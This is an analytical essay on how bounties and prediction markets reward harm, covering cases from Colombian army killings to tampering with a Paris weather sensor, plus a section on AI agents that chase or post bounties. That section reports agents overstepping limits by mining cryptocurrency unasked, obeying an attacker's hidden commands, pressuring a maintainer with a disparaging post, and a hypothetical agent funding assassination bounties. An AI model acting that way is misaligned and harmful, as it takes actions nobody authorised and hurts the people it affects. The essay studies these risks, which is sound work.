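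Commanders also ranked units by the number of people they killed. From 2005, the personnel files of some battalion commanders set a minimum number of kills. Later targets required increases of 20% and then 10% on the previous year, regardless of the unit's size or purpose. After a senior commander visited an artillery and air defence battalion in late 2005 and threatened to remove officers who did not produce kills, the battalion reported 28 kills in under three years, more than half of which were murders.

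A bicycle is a very small reward (B in the condition for profitable harm), but soldiers who reported a kill also avoided punishment for having none. They had little reason to fear being caught, because staff in the operations sections altered orders to make the fake battles look lawful, and others changed the scenes of the deaths and obstructed inquiries. In one unit that was supposed to fight kidnapping, at least 91 million pesos from a secret fund for paying informants went on guns, recruiters and other costs of the killings, so the soldiers who carried out the murders did not have to cover these expenses themselves.

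In the units that the tribunal reviewed, the number of victims rose from 24 in 2004 to 53 in 2005, 183 in 2006 and 257 in 2007. In 2006 and 2007, the defence ministry was introducing measures that favoured captures over kills, but brigade commanders kept demanding bodies. The Red Cross and the United Nations had been reporting widespread murders to them since at least early 2006, and the commanders dismissed the reports as "legal warfare" by the enemy.

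The timing alone can't separate the effect of the rewards from that of the threats or a general culture of impunity. *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) compared areas under different commanders. It found that false positives rose more where brigades were led by colonels, who had more to gain from promotion than generals did, and where local courts were weaker. Both findings fit the condition well, since ambition raises the value of a kill and weak courts lower r.

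Confessions support the tribunal's account. By April 2025 it had charged 148 people, and 91 of them had accepted responsibility. In November 2026 it sentenced five former soldiers for crimes against 35 victims in the town of Dabeiba, according to El Espectador's *JEP emite tercera sentencia* (2026). Six days later the tribunal named ten retired generals as among those most responsible for 2,702 killings between 2005 and 2008, according to Radio Santa Fe's *JEP identifica a 10 generales retirados del Ejército como máximos responsables* (2026). This was not a conviction, and the tribunal asked generals on the list to acknowledge their part.

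### Bets against shares before an attack

Robin Hanson sees the small number of known saboteurs in the stock market as a reason not to worry much about prediction markets. The first of two cases that test this argument came after September 11, 2001, when newspapers reported that someone had bought an unusual number of put options, which gain value when a share price falls, on the two airlines whose planes the terrorists had hijacked.

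US regulators and the FBI traced the trades, and the 9/11 Commission published the explanation in its 2004 report. A single US institution with no conceivable ties to al-Qaeda had bought 95% of the United Airlines put options on September 6. As part of the same strategy, it bought 115,000 shares in American Airlines on September 10, which would make no sense for someone who knew about the attacks. A newsletter had recommended many of the suspicious trades in American Airlines to its subscribers on September 9.

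The economist Allen Poteshman (2006), in *Unusual Option Market Activity and the Terrorist Attacks of September 11, 2001*, found that the buying was unusual by historical standards and consistent with advance knowledge. Statistics can show that a trade was unusual, but investigators needed the traders' names and their other trades to find the innocent explanation. On a market with anonymous accounts, investigators might never have been able to clear an innocent trader or identify a guilty one.

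The inquiry shows that al-Qaeda did not make money from these trades, but it does not rule out that terrorists could have, since airline shares fell sharply. The plotters had spent years on an attack they cared about for other reasons, and a large bet would have risked exposing it.

On April 11, 2017, a man bombed the Borussia Dortmund football team's bus to profit from a fall in the club's share price. Three bombs exploded beside the bus as it took the team to a Champions League match, injuring the defender Marc Bartra and a police officer. Letters at the scene claimed the attack for Islamists, but ten days later the police arrested a 28-year-old man who had borrowed money to buy put options on the club's shares. He had placed the order through the internet connection of the team's hotel, where he was also staying. In November 2018, a Dortmund court convicted him of 28 attempted murders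 and sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

Football clubs are unusually exposed to this kind of attack because much of their value is in a few players who travel together. Even so, one man had to try to kill a whole team to lower its club's share price, and the shares fell by only a few per cent. A contract that paid out if the match did not go ahead that evening would have been much easier to win, because the organisers postponed it to the next day.

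The case shows that someone was willing to attack people to profit from a share price. It also supports Hanson's explanation for why such attacks are rare, since the bomber gained little and left a trail of trades in his own name. However, the known cases leave out any sabotage that passed for an accident.

### Offers for violence online

Jim Bell expected anonymous payers to reach willing killers through the internet, and criminals now do something similar. Europol, the European Union's police agency, calls it "violence as a service". In April 2025 Europol started a task force called GRIMM with national police forces, and in December it reported 193 arrests from the first six months. Those arrested included 63 people suspected of carrying out or planning attacks, 84 recruiters, 40 people who had helped in other ways, and six who had ordered the violence.

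These numbers count arrests, not convictions, and depend on whom the police chose to pursue. Still, a truly open bounty would not need 84 recruiters, so the people who order attacks apparently want somebody to choose the attackers, instruct them and check that they do the job. The low number of arrests among the people paying also suggests that they stay anonymous much more successfully than the people who take the money, many of whom are teenagers.

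Courts have dealt with similar offers for sabotage. In October 2025, a London judge sentenced Dylan Earl to 17 years for organising an arson attack on a warehouse in Leyton that held supplies for Ukraine. Earl had been dealing online with someone using an account linked to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. The fire did about £1 million of damage, but the person using the account later complained that Earl had acted too soon.

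A month later, a court in Vilnius sentenced a young Ukrainian to three years and four months for setting fire to an IKEA store in 2024, when he was 17. Prosecutors said his handlers had promised him €10,000 and a used BMW. Both attacks involved real money and put people nearby in serious danger. In each case, the payer dealt with particular recruits instead of promising to pay whoever lit the fire first.

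It can also be hard to tell whether someone offering a bounty means it. In January 2026 a Chicago jury acquitted a man accused of offering $10,000 on Snapchat for the murder of a senior Border Patrol commander. Nobody had attacked the commander, and the defence said the messages were gossip. An offer like this could still be dangerous if a stranger took it seriously, but counting such offers would overstate how many people are ready to pay.

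### Who collected and how they proved it

The cases differ in who could claim the money and in what they had to show.

| Case | Payer | Collectors | Proof of success | Harm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance murders | Insurers | Named relatives, creditors or impostors | A death that looked natural, accidental or the work of others | Individual murders | Convictions, but no reliable rate |
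| Hanoi rats | French colonial city | Anyone with a tail | A tail | Wasted money, perhaps more rats | Archives, but no measure of the fraud |
| Indian snakes | Provincial governments | Anyone with a snake | A snake | None proved from breeding | Rumours of breeding, none confirmed |
| Colombian killings | Army and state | Soldiers and officers | A body and a combat report | 7,961 victims by the official count | Tribunal findings and confessions |
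| Dortmund bombing | The other side of the options trade | A trader using his own account | A fall in the share price | Two people injured | Conviction |
| Online offers | Mostly hidden clients | Recruits | An attack that the client could see or read about | Injuries, deaths and arson | Convictions and police figures |

Rewards can lead to large-scale harm even when the people claiming them are not anonymous. The Colombian army knew the name of every soldier it rewarded. The soldiers were insiders who controlled the scene, the witnesses and the paperwork, and they had more protection from investigators than an anonymous stranger would have had. Hanoi's tail sellers were outsiders, but they could pass off tails from farmed rats because a clerk could not tell them from the tails of sewer rats.

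Fraud was easiest where the payer rewarded evidence of success that people could produce without succeeding. Officials in Hanoi wanted fewer rats but paid for rat tails. Colombian commanders said they wanted to weaken the guerrillas but rewarded bodies, and a murdered farmer dressed in a guerrilla's uniform counted the same as a fighter. The Dortmund bomber could not fake a fall in the share price, because thousands of other investors set it.

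People also have more reason to check claims carefully when false ones hurt them. An insurer pays from its own funds, so it has good reason to investigate a suspicious death. A Colombian brigade commander who exposed a false kill would have lowered his unit's ranking and put his career at risk. Hanoi's health officials had less to lose by asking questions, but for three months the rising totals made their campaign look like a success.

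## Tampering in working prediction markets

Unlike the Pentagon's market, which never took a bet, today's exchanges take billions of dollars in bets, and critics have made many complaints about their traders. Many of these complaints concern people who knew about an event in advance but did not cause it. They may have broken the law, and they took money from other traders, but the market gave them no reason to change anything. The cases that matter for outcome bounties are those in which someone caused the event, altered the source used to settle the bet, or pressured the person whose report would settle it.

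### Knowing about an event and causing it

In April 2026 Gannon Van Dyke, a US special forces soldier, pleaded not guilty to charges over bets he allegedly placed on Polymarket about the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). If the charges are true, he profited from secret information. The raid would have gone ahead without his bet, so Δ, the rise in the event's probability in the condition for profitable harm, was zero.

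People with secret information about an event often have some control over its outcome, so they may be able to cause the result they bet on as well as predict it. A soldier who bet that a raid would fail would have a reason to make it fail. Kalshi, the largest US-based exchange, has suspended three congressional candidates for betting on their own races. A candidate who bets on losing can easily lose on purpose, whereas a bet on winning only adds a reason to campaign.

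Insider bets can also do harm without changing the bettor's behaviour. *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, by Mitts and Ofir, describes six new Polymarket accounts that made about $1.2 million by betting on a US strike on Iran shortly before it happened on February 28, 2026. One account placed its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance of a strike. Anyone in Tehran watching for such trades might have had an hour's warning.

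Long-shot bets on military and defence events won 52% of the time, compared with 25% across all political markets, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets*. The gap points to inside knowledge rather than tampering, since hardly any trader can cause a military event to win a bet. Some of the gap may also come from traders who follow the news carefully and can sometimes foresee the outcome in the last hours before a contract closes, before the price moves.

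### The Paris weather station

In April 2026, Polymarket's daily contracts on the highest temperature in Paris depended on a single sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport, run by the national weather service, Météo-France. The afternoon of April 6 averaged about 18°C. Around seven in the evening, when the air would normally be cooling, the reading jumped by 4°C and then fell back. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that members of Infoclimat, an association of weather enthusiasts, flagged the jump that night.

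Another temperature spike occurred on April 15. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), the temperature had reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and fallen to 16.9°C, then jumped to 21.9°C in 12 minutes while the humidity plunged. No other station in the area recorded the spike.

Several accounts profited from this. On April 6, an account less than a month old bet $735 on a high of 21°C and won nearly $14,000, plus $2,200 from a bet that the high would not be 18°C, according to DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather*. Reports differ on whether the winning temperature was 21°C or 22°C, and Mealha (2026), in *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?*, puts one user's profit that day at almost €30,000. On April 15, an account called xX25Xx made a $21,398 profit on a $119 stake. NPR's *French police probe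 suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) adds that the stake was 20 times the account's usual bet and that the owner deleted the account after meteorologists ruled out a natural cause.

On April 15 the trader paid $119 to bet that 18°C would not be the day's high, and the contracts returned $21,517. With evening approaching, the price was about 0.55 cents per dollar of payout, which implied roughly a 1 in 180 chance. The first account's main bet on April 6 cost about 5 cents per dollar of payout.

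A third winner looks less suspicious. DL News reports that another account turned $500 into more than $3,000 on April 15 by betting on a high of exactly 22°C, so it paid at most 17 cents per dollar of payout. That is thirty times the price the other trader paid to bet against a high of 18°C. The two must have bought at different times, because a high of 22°C would win both bets, and the bet on 22°C could hardly have cost more than the bet against 18°C at the same moment. The owner of the third account may have bought in the morning on a hunch, or in the evening after seeing the reading climb.

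Traders bet about $1.4 million on the two days combined, and each day's total was more than double the usual volume for Paris in April. After its technicians inspected the station, Météo-France filed a complaint with the airport gendarmerie for tampering with an automated data processing system. It cited physical findings on one of the instruments as well as the data. On April 19 Polymarket switched to a station at Le Bourget, another Paris airport. According to Mealha, Polymarket did not cancel the earlier contracts or refund the losers.

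The police had opened an investigation by late April. In July the French gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket, according to *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity* (Mamudi, 2026). By early December there were no public reports of arrests or charges over the sensor.

### What the Paris bets were worth to a tamperer

If whoever placed the $119 bet also planned to interfere with the sensor, and expected to succeed four times in five, the expected payout was 0.8 × $21,517, or about $17,200. Subtracting the stake leaves about $17,100. If travel, equipment and an evening's work cost another $500 (c), the plan had a positive expected profit as long as r × F, the chance of punishment times its cost, was less than about $16,600.

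French law allows up to five years in prison and a fine of €150,000 for this offence, although a first offender could expect much less. Someone who valued the likely punishment as a $200,000 loss would expect to profit only if the chance of being punished was below about 8%. For someone who expected only a fine and some embarrassment, equivalent to a loss of perhaps $50,000, the limit would be 33%. For the $735 bet on April 6, the limits are lower, at about 5% and 20%, because the contracts cost more and paid less.

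These are modest profits for a serious crime, but in an open market it takes only one person who lives near the airport and thinks the police won't investigate. Warming one instrument costs little, while no amount of money could raise the temperature of Paris by 4°C.

The bettor's calculation also leaves out the danger to everyone else. Pilots and controllers use the station's data to choose runways and to take off and land. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who reported the anomaly to Météo-France, told Insurance Journal that a mistake in the data could be dangerous. He was watching the station because his firm certifies insurance policies that pay out on weather readings without proof of loss. A false reading could trigger those payouts too.

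### The hairdryer

The hairdryer is the most famous detail of the case and one of the least certain. Weather enthusiasts on Infoclimat's forum and traders on Discord guessed that someone had used a battery-powered hairdryer, and others suggested a lighter. Hallali considered a portable source of heat plausible. Travel Extra's headline, *Meteo-France says hairdryer was used to alter temperature readings at Paris CDG*, attributes the claim to the weather service, but the statement quoted in the article mentions no device.

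The jumps and the winning bets are well documented. Tampering is very likely, because two sharp evening spikes appeared at one station and nowhere nearby, and the agency found something physically wrong with an instrument. It is reasonable to suspect that whoever tampered also bet, since it is hard to think of another reason to do it twice. It is unknown which account belonged to that person, or whether one person was behind both evenings. A trader who lived nearby or was lucky could have made the same $21,398 without tampering.

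Infoclimat raised the alarm within hours of the first spike on April 6, but this did not prevent a second. Polymarket kept using the same sensor for almost two weeks.

### Changing the map or the vote

A resolution source can also be a web page. The Institute for the Study of War, a US research organisation, publishes a map of the front line in Ukraine that Polymarket has used to settle bets on which towns Russia will capture. On the night of November 15, 2025, someone changed the map to falsely show a Russian advance in the town of Myrnohrad, just as a contract on Myrnohrad was due to settle. Traders had bet more than $1 million on that contract. The institute removed the change before the next day's work began and called it unauthorised.

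Only someone with access to the map could have made that change. The market's openness mattered because it let strangers stake a million dollars on a line on the map, which made anyone who could move the line worth bribing. The institute had not agreed to settle bets and presumably didn't hire its map-makers with that role in mind. It isn't public whether the person who made the edit had a bet or took money from someone who did.

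Traders can sometimes buy votes on how a contract is settled. Polymarket sends disputed contracts to a vote among holders of the cryptocurrency UMA, in proportion to their coins. In March 2025 about $7 million had been traded on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump before April. There was no deal, but the vote went to "yes" after one large holder used three accounts to vote with about five million coins, roughly a quarter of the total cast. Polymarket conceded that the result was not what its users had expected but refused to give refunds.

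Voters who side with the majority earn a reward and those in the minority lose some of their coins, which is meant to keep voters honest. This works if each voter expects the others to tell the truth. But when one holder has a quarter of the vote, voting with that holder may be the safest choice. The second trader in Chakraborty and Das's model likewise goes along with the first because opposing them pays less. Nobody has shown that the large holder had bet on the contract, and some voters may have honestly read its wording differently.

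### Threats to a journalist

On March 10, 2026, Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of the Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground outside the town of Beit Shemesh and hurt nobody. He did not know that his report was settling a bet. Traders had wagered more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Intercepted missiles did not count under the rules, so anyone who had bet on "no" needed the explosion to have come from falling debris.

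Fabian (2026), in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*, describes growing pressure to change his news story. It began with polite emails asking for a correction. Someone then forged a reply in which Fabian appeared to agree, and circulated it online. An acquaintance of a journalist at another outlet asked for the story to be changed, and the journalist passed the request on. The journalist later found that the acquaintance had bet on Polymarket. The acquaintance offered the journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian.

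Over the following weekend, a man calling himself Haim sent Fabian messages that mentioned his parents, siblings and neighbourhood, and set deadlines for a correction. Haim wrote that Fabian was about to cost "us" $900,000, and that they would spend at least as much to "finish" him. The Washington Post reviewed one of the messages, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Fabian went to the police and did not change his report. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts of those involved and would pass their details to the authorities.

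The $900,000 is Haim's own figure, and people who make threats exaggerate. If it was accurate, threatening Fabian could have been worthwhile even with little hope of success. Sending a message takes almost no money or effort, so c is close to zero. If the threats had raised the chance of winning by just one percentage point, they would have been worth $9,000 on average. With a penalty equivalent to $100,000, they would have been profitable if the chance of punishment was below 9%. The threats may have raised the chance of winning by less than one point, since rescue workers had confirmed the impact and footage showed a huge explosion, so a change to one liveblog might not have decided the market's outcome.

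Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) treats the case as an example of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Stakes are supposed to make traders look harder for the truth, but a trader who already holds a losing position gains nothing from finding it and may lose less by attacking the source.

Fabian worried that a less scrupulous reporter would take a share of the winnings. That would be much harder to discover than a threat or a refused bribe, which a reporter has good reason to make public. A reporter who took the money would keep quiet, and readers would see an ordinary correction.

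### Words chosen to settle bets

One person can decide the result of some contracts by speaking. On October 30, 2025, at the end of a call with investors, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, said he had been following a prediction market on what the company would say. He then read out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking, and Web3". Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket had bet roughly $84,000 on which words would be said.

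Armstrong treated it as a joke and said it had happened spontaneously when a colleague posted a link. There was no sign that he had bet. Still, the losing bettors lost money because he could settle the contracts without giving anything up. The call would have sounded much the same if he had wanted a share of the $84,000 or had been doing a friend a favour.

Betting's role is harder to establish when spectators disrupt sport. In the summer of 2025, people threw sex toys onto the court at several games of the WNBA, the American women's basketball league, and Polymarket users bet on whether it would happen again. Anyone with a ticket could bet that it would and then throw one. However, promoters of a new cryptocurrency said they had organised some of the incidents for publicity, and one man told police that his was a joke meant to go viral. The stunts might well have continued without betting.

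### Augur's death contracts

Augur, an exchange where users could bet on deaths, had already opened by then, and it did not lead to any known killings. It launched in July 2018 as a set of smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, and anyone could propose a wager. Within three weeks, users had created bets on the deaths of national leaders, celebrities and technology executives, according to Bloomberg Opinion's *Next on the Blockchain*.

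Augur's critics pointed out that it combined most of the features Jim Bell had wanted. Users went by pseudonyms and paid in cryptocurrency, no operator could reject a contract, and anyone could copy the code if the authorities prosecuted its creators. That same month, Augur's developers gave up their power to shut the network down.

The sums seem to have been far too small to tempt anybody. Neither Bloomberg Opinion nor McCullagh gives the total staked, but the bet on President Trump that caused the scare was apparently one person's joke. If a killer had a 60% chance of success against a guarded president, had a 50% chance of being caught, and viewed life in prison as equivalent to losing $5 million, the payout would have to exceed about $4.2 million for the plan to make sense. Other traders would have to have staked most of that on Trump's survival.

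The killer would also have depended on Augur's "reporters", the users who decided how each contract ended. McCullagh notes that the developers had let reporters declare a contract invalid because it was unethical. An assassin could therefore have killed somebody and then had the reporters vote the contract invalid. If the reporters disagreed for long enough, Augur could have split into two networks, one that tolerated assassination markets and one that didn't.

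Like Hanson, Bloomberg Opinion compared such bets with the stock market. It thought an assassin could make more money trading stocks, and a liar could profit there without killing anyone. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report an explosion at the White House, and US shares briefly lost over $130 billion. The comparison fails for someone like a local judge, whose death would not move share prices.

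The point about lying has held up better. In Paris and Myrnohrad, and in the messages to Fabian, someone tried to change what people would believe about an event. They had either failed to change the event itself or never hoped to.

### How much tampering goes unseen

Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and says it passed that number in the first three months of 2026. These counts are a poor measure of tampering because an investigation may end without a finding of wrongdoing, ABC News describes the investigations as part of an effort against insider trading, and the number of trades was also rising quickly.

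Odd trades can also wrongly suggest insider trading. In November 2026 the New York Times raised questions about a Polymarket trader's winning bets on Senate races. Abrams (2026), in *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory in NYT's 'suspicious' election betting*, looked at the trader's wider history and found that it suggested other explanations. Among hundreds of thousands of accounts, some will win on long shots by luck, and people write about those accounts.

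Investigators can often trace a suspicious trade on the blockchain only as far as a company that holds money for thousands of customers, and they need a subpoena to learn the customer's name. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* makes this point about insiders, but it applies equally to someone who tampers with a sensor. In the Paris case, anyone could see the accounts and the winnings within days, but months later no one had been publicly named.

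The number of known cases is therefore a minimum, and those cases are probably unrepresentative. The Paris tampering came to light because hobbyists, an insurance specialist and annoyed traders were all watching the same thermometer, and because the jumps in temperature were implausibly large. Fabian was able to write about his harassment in a newspaper. If tampering only made an announcement slightly late or added one word to a speech, nobody would notice anything strange.

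Exchanges now list thousands of new contracts a month, and critics have searched hard for scandals. If bettors were regularly injuring people or wrecking public events, at least a few would have been caught, as the Dortmund bomber was. Violence to win prediction market bets is therefore unlikely to be many times more common than the published cases suggest, though quiet tampering with words and records could be.

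Manipulating the bitcoin price to win bets on it is the only kind of tampering that has left enough data to estimate its scale without catching anyone. Dai and colleagues, whose model of these bets appeared earlier, also tracked where the money went in Polymarket's five-minute contracts. They classed as manipulated the 10% of contracts with the most unusual burst of bitcoin trading in the last ten seconds, about 1,600 in all. They chose the 10% cut-off rather than measuring how often manipulation occurred, so they may have included some contracts that weren't manipulated and missed some that were.

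A side that the market rated at 90% or better just before the close lost 1% of the time in ordinary contracts, but 34% of the time in suspect contracts where a late burst of trading went against it. Over two months, 821 of roughly 243,000 accounts made $8.2 million from the suspect contracts, an average of about $10,000 each, and broke even on their other contracts. Most of the $8.2 million came from ordinary retail traders.

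Dai and colleagues selected those accounts because they had won, so some may only have been lucky. The late trades seem unlikely to have been hedges by dealers who had sold the contracts, a possibility they also considered. A dealer has almost nothing left to hedge once one side is nearly certain to win, and the late bursts often reversed the result in those contracts.

In August 2026 Polymarket began settling the contracts on an average price instead of the price at one instant. The average soon covered the last 60 seconds, so a ten-second push moved the result only a sixth as far. In the 79 days before the change, 921 accounts picked out in the same way made $7.4 million on suspect contracts. In the next 79 days they made $8,000. The late bursts of bitcoin trading also mostly stopped. Lucky winners would have done worse in the second period anyway, but luck can't explain the change in bitcoin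 trading.

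## AI agents that collect and post bounties

So many AI agents competed for software bounties in 2026 that some volunteer projects stopped offering them. Other agents posted paid tasks for people to do. An agent faces the same checks as a human bounty hunter, but its attempts cost much less. An agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet can also pay strangers who don't know that an AI hired them.

### Agents with their own money

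Marino and Juels (2025) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that agents with access to blockchains can do harm in new ways. They group these under three headings. "Autonomy" means that nobody can easily stop or reverse an agent's transactions. A bank can freeze an account or cancel a mistaken transfer, but most blockchains have nobody in charge who could do either. "Anonymity" means that investigators may be unable to connect a wallet to a particular agent, or even to tell whether an agent or a person controls it. "Automaticity" means that a smart contract pays as soon as someone meets its conditions, so an agent can attract helpers who would not trust it to pay voluntarily.

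In their main example, someone tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit. The agent sets up a pyramid scheme, bets the proceeds on the deaths of politicians, and publishes a smart contract that offers a bounty for killing them. The contract could keep attracting killers after someone shut the agent down, and the killers might never learn that an agent had made the offer.

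The real incidents they describe are much less sinister. An agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. Another agent, AIxbt, lost about $100,000 to an attacker who secretly gave it commands. In the most relevant case, an agent that researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba were developing began mining cryptocurrency without being asked. This is evidence that an agent can start acquiring money on its own initiative, but not that one would pay for a killing.

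The idea of automaticity draws on 2016 work on criminal smart contracts, in which Juels and others found that code can replace trust between strangers. The need for such trust was a weakness of Jim Bell's fund, whose anonymous operator could have kept the money. If a smart contract raised a killer's chance of being paid from one in ten to nine in ten, the same bounty would be worth nine times as much to them.

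However, a smart contract can't observe a killing. It depends on a resolution source to report what happened, and people can bribe, threaten or fool that source, as the Paris weather station and the threats to Emanuel Fabian showed. The killer no longer has to trust the payer but still has to trust whoever supplies the report.

Marino and Juels concede several objections. Exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money can identify their customers, and companies that issue coins tied to the dollar can freeze them. Investigators can sometimes use the public ledger to find out who owns a wallet, and the Ethereum network has reversed transactions at least once. They also accept that developers may learn to make agents reliably safe.

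Critics could also object that blockchains already enabled these harms before AI agents were involved. Marino and Juels reply that agents work at a larger scale, make mistakes and can adopt intermediate goals that nobody gave them. For assassination bounties, this reply is only partly convincing. A contract that pays killers is equally dangerous whether a person or an agent funds it, so agents add to the danger only if they post contracts that people would not have posted. The paper cites no case of an agent doing so.

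### How the profit condition changes for an agent

A harmful act is profitable when the bounty times the rise in the chance of success exceeds the cost of the act plus the expected penalty (B × Δ > c + r × F). For an agent, c is mostly the price of computing. If an agent can attempt a $100 bounty for 50 cents, with no expected penalty, the attempt is worthwhile at any chance of success above 0.5%. A person who would need two hours, and values each at $20, would need a chance above 40%.

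Low costs help dishonest attempts as much as honest ones. If a forged result would fool one reviewer in a hundred, forging it by hand would not be worth a person's afternoon, but someone who had an agent forge it would double their money on average, as long as nobody punished failed attempts.

Prison and disgrace don't deter software, so they can deter only the operator, meaning the person or company that runs the agent. Even then, they work only if investigators can trace the agent to the operator and a court would hold the operator responsible. An operator who has told an agent just to make money may not know that it is about to do something harmful, in which case the operator's scruples can't prevent it.

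An operator who runs many copies of an agent can profit from a trick that rarely works, but each attempt also gives investigators another chance to catch the operator. If each of 1,000 attempts independently has a 0.1% chance of being traced to the operator, the chance that at least one is traced is about 63%.

The main safeguard is that developers train models to refuse harmful requests, which has the same effect as a very high c. Ten million copies of one model have all had the same training, whereas ten million people who see a bounty will include some with few scruples. But operators can pick the model that refuses least, and refusals are not perfectly consistent. A model that refuses 99% of the time will comply about ten times in 1,000 independent attempts. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) cites a test by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which researchers posed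 as people planning violent attacks. Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses.

A model must also recognise the harm before it can refuse. This is easier when a user asks for help with an attack than when the user asks the agent to make money and the agent itself comes up with the harmful step. Only experiments can show how often agents choose such steps when they are paid solely for the result.

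### Agents on software bounty boards

Some operators give their agents very loose instructions. In *I'm an AI Agent Who Submitted 4 Bounty PRs in One Night*, sami openlife claims to be an autonomous agent with $600 and 30 days to become self-sustaining. It says its owner told it to "go make money" and gave it access to GitHub, the website where most open-source projects keep their code and anyone can propose changes. In one night, it says, it submitted work for four bounties from a project that offered $50 to $200 for each.

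The Algora board lists bounties on open-source tasks. Each project's maintainers, who are mostly volunteers, look after its code and decide which work to accept. Many people can work on the same task, but usually only the one whose work is accepted gets paid. In 2026 a post spread online about an agent that had worked unsupervised for 22 hours and earned $16.88. In *Testing Claude's ability to earn money on open-source bounties*, a developer called ztc00 describes trying to repeat this with Anthropic's model Claude and a $20 budget.

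The test produced no successful submissions, according to a summary by ClawdBytes. Every genuine bounty between $50 and $1,000 had attracted from 8 to 158 attempts within hours. The bounty with 158 attempts was worth $170, or $1.08 per attempt if each had an equal chance of winning. An "attempt" is only a comment saying that someone is working on the task, but at least ten had already led to finished submissions. Because maintainers reviewed work slowly, a mediocre submission that arrived first tended to beat a perfect one that arrived ninth.

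These figures come from one person's two-day test, and accounts differ on whether it covered 60 tasks or 80. Other individual tests differ on how much agents can earn. Hopkins Jesse (2026) had an agent check more than 200 tasks and found none worth attempting (*I Scanned GitHub Bounties Every Day for 27 Days*). In *I Let an AI Agent Hunt Open Source Bounties for 96 Hours*, zk0x reports that an agent made over 240 submissions in late May and early June 2026, that projects accepted 72 of them, and that it earned $500 to $800. That is about $5 to $8 an hour, or $2 to $3 per submission.

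All of these people were writing for an audience that likes dramatic results, and anyone whose agent was making good money would have had a reason not to publish. The tests do show that a single operator can send dozens of submissions a day. Projects did not accept about 170 of zk0x's submissions, and many of those will have taken up some of a maintainer's time.

### What the submissions cost maintainers

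The problem is worst for security reports, because maintainers can't safely ignore them. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation says a popular project used to receive two or three reports a week. Some now get hundreds at once, and checking one can take two to eight unpaid hours. Geerling, who manages over 300 projects, complains in *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet* that people with agents want quick cash from bounties and have no interest in the software.

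Until the end of January 2026, the project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ran a bug bounty that paid people for reporting security flaws. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports in 2025 were legitimate. At that rate, maintainers have to check at least 20 reports to find one real flaw. By Robinson's figures, this would take 40 to 160 hours, though obviously bad reports presumably take less time to check.

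Stenberg ended the bounty to remove the incentive to submit junk reports. In March the project resumed taking reports through HackerOne, a platform that handles them, but no longer paid for them. In April Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that junk was no longer a problem, even though reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025. Willison (2026) reports in *The pressure* that by May the team was getting more than one report a day, most of them credible, and Stenberg was working longer hours than ever.

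The drop in junk reports after curl removed the money could have other causes. AI models were improving quickly during the same months, and curl had also changed how people submitted reports. Liu, Lyu and colleagues note in *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) that a maintainer of the Linux kernel saw a similar shift from junk to real reports, which curl's decision can't have caused. The rise in volume also shows that people had reasons other than the bounty to send reports.

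Liu and colleagues used AI models, with human checks, to classify 120,918 bug reports submitted to 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026. The share with known or suspected AI involvement rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Of the AI-involved reports that maintainers reached a verdict on, the share they confirmed rose by about five percentage points a quarter.

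Reports were more likely to be valid if AI had helped to reproduce the bug, but not if it had helped to write the report. Maintainers rejected 24% of AI-generated demonstrations of a bug, compared with 5% of others. They also took fewer actions on reports of bugs that AI had discovered than on other reports, possibly to protect their time.

The study covers ordinary bug reports, most of them unpaid. It is good evidence that AI-assisted reports were improving in general but were still a minority. We can't use it to judge whether bounties attract worse ones, because someone chasing a bounty may care only whether the report gets accepted, while people who report a bug in software they use want it fixed.

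Platforms that run bug bounties for companies have responded with deposits, limits on submissions and bans. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) reports that one of them, Bugcrowd, cited a 334% increase in its queue over three weeks. The paper points out that such rules burden honest researchers but not criminals, who exploit flaws without reporting them. In its model, stricter rules cut the number of expert researchers looking for serious flaws from about 26 to 9. For a company that can check reports for free, total costs rise by 9%, because criminals reach more of the flaws first. If checking has a moderate cost, the savings from fewer junk reports almost offset this increase, and at higher checking costs the stricter rules save the company money overall.

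The exact numbers depend on assumptions about how researchers and criminals behave, but a rule that deters low-effort attempts also deters some of the people the bounty was meant to attract. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) announced a blunter option that lets maintainers accept code only from approved collaborators or turn off outside submissions altogether, but projects that use it give up help from strangers.

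Maintainers who judge a submission are also the resolution source for any bounty attached to it. In February 2026 an agent allegedly published a disparaging blog post about Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the charting tool Matplotlib, after he rejected its work. The agent apologised the next day. Axios mentions no bounty, so money may not have been involved. But the post put pressure on a judge over a decision, as in Fabian's case, and an agent can easily write many such posts.

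### Bounties that nobody meant to pay

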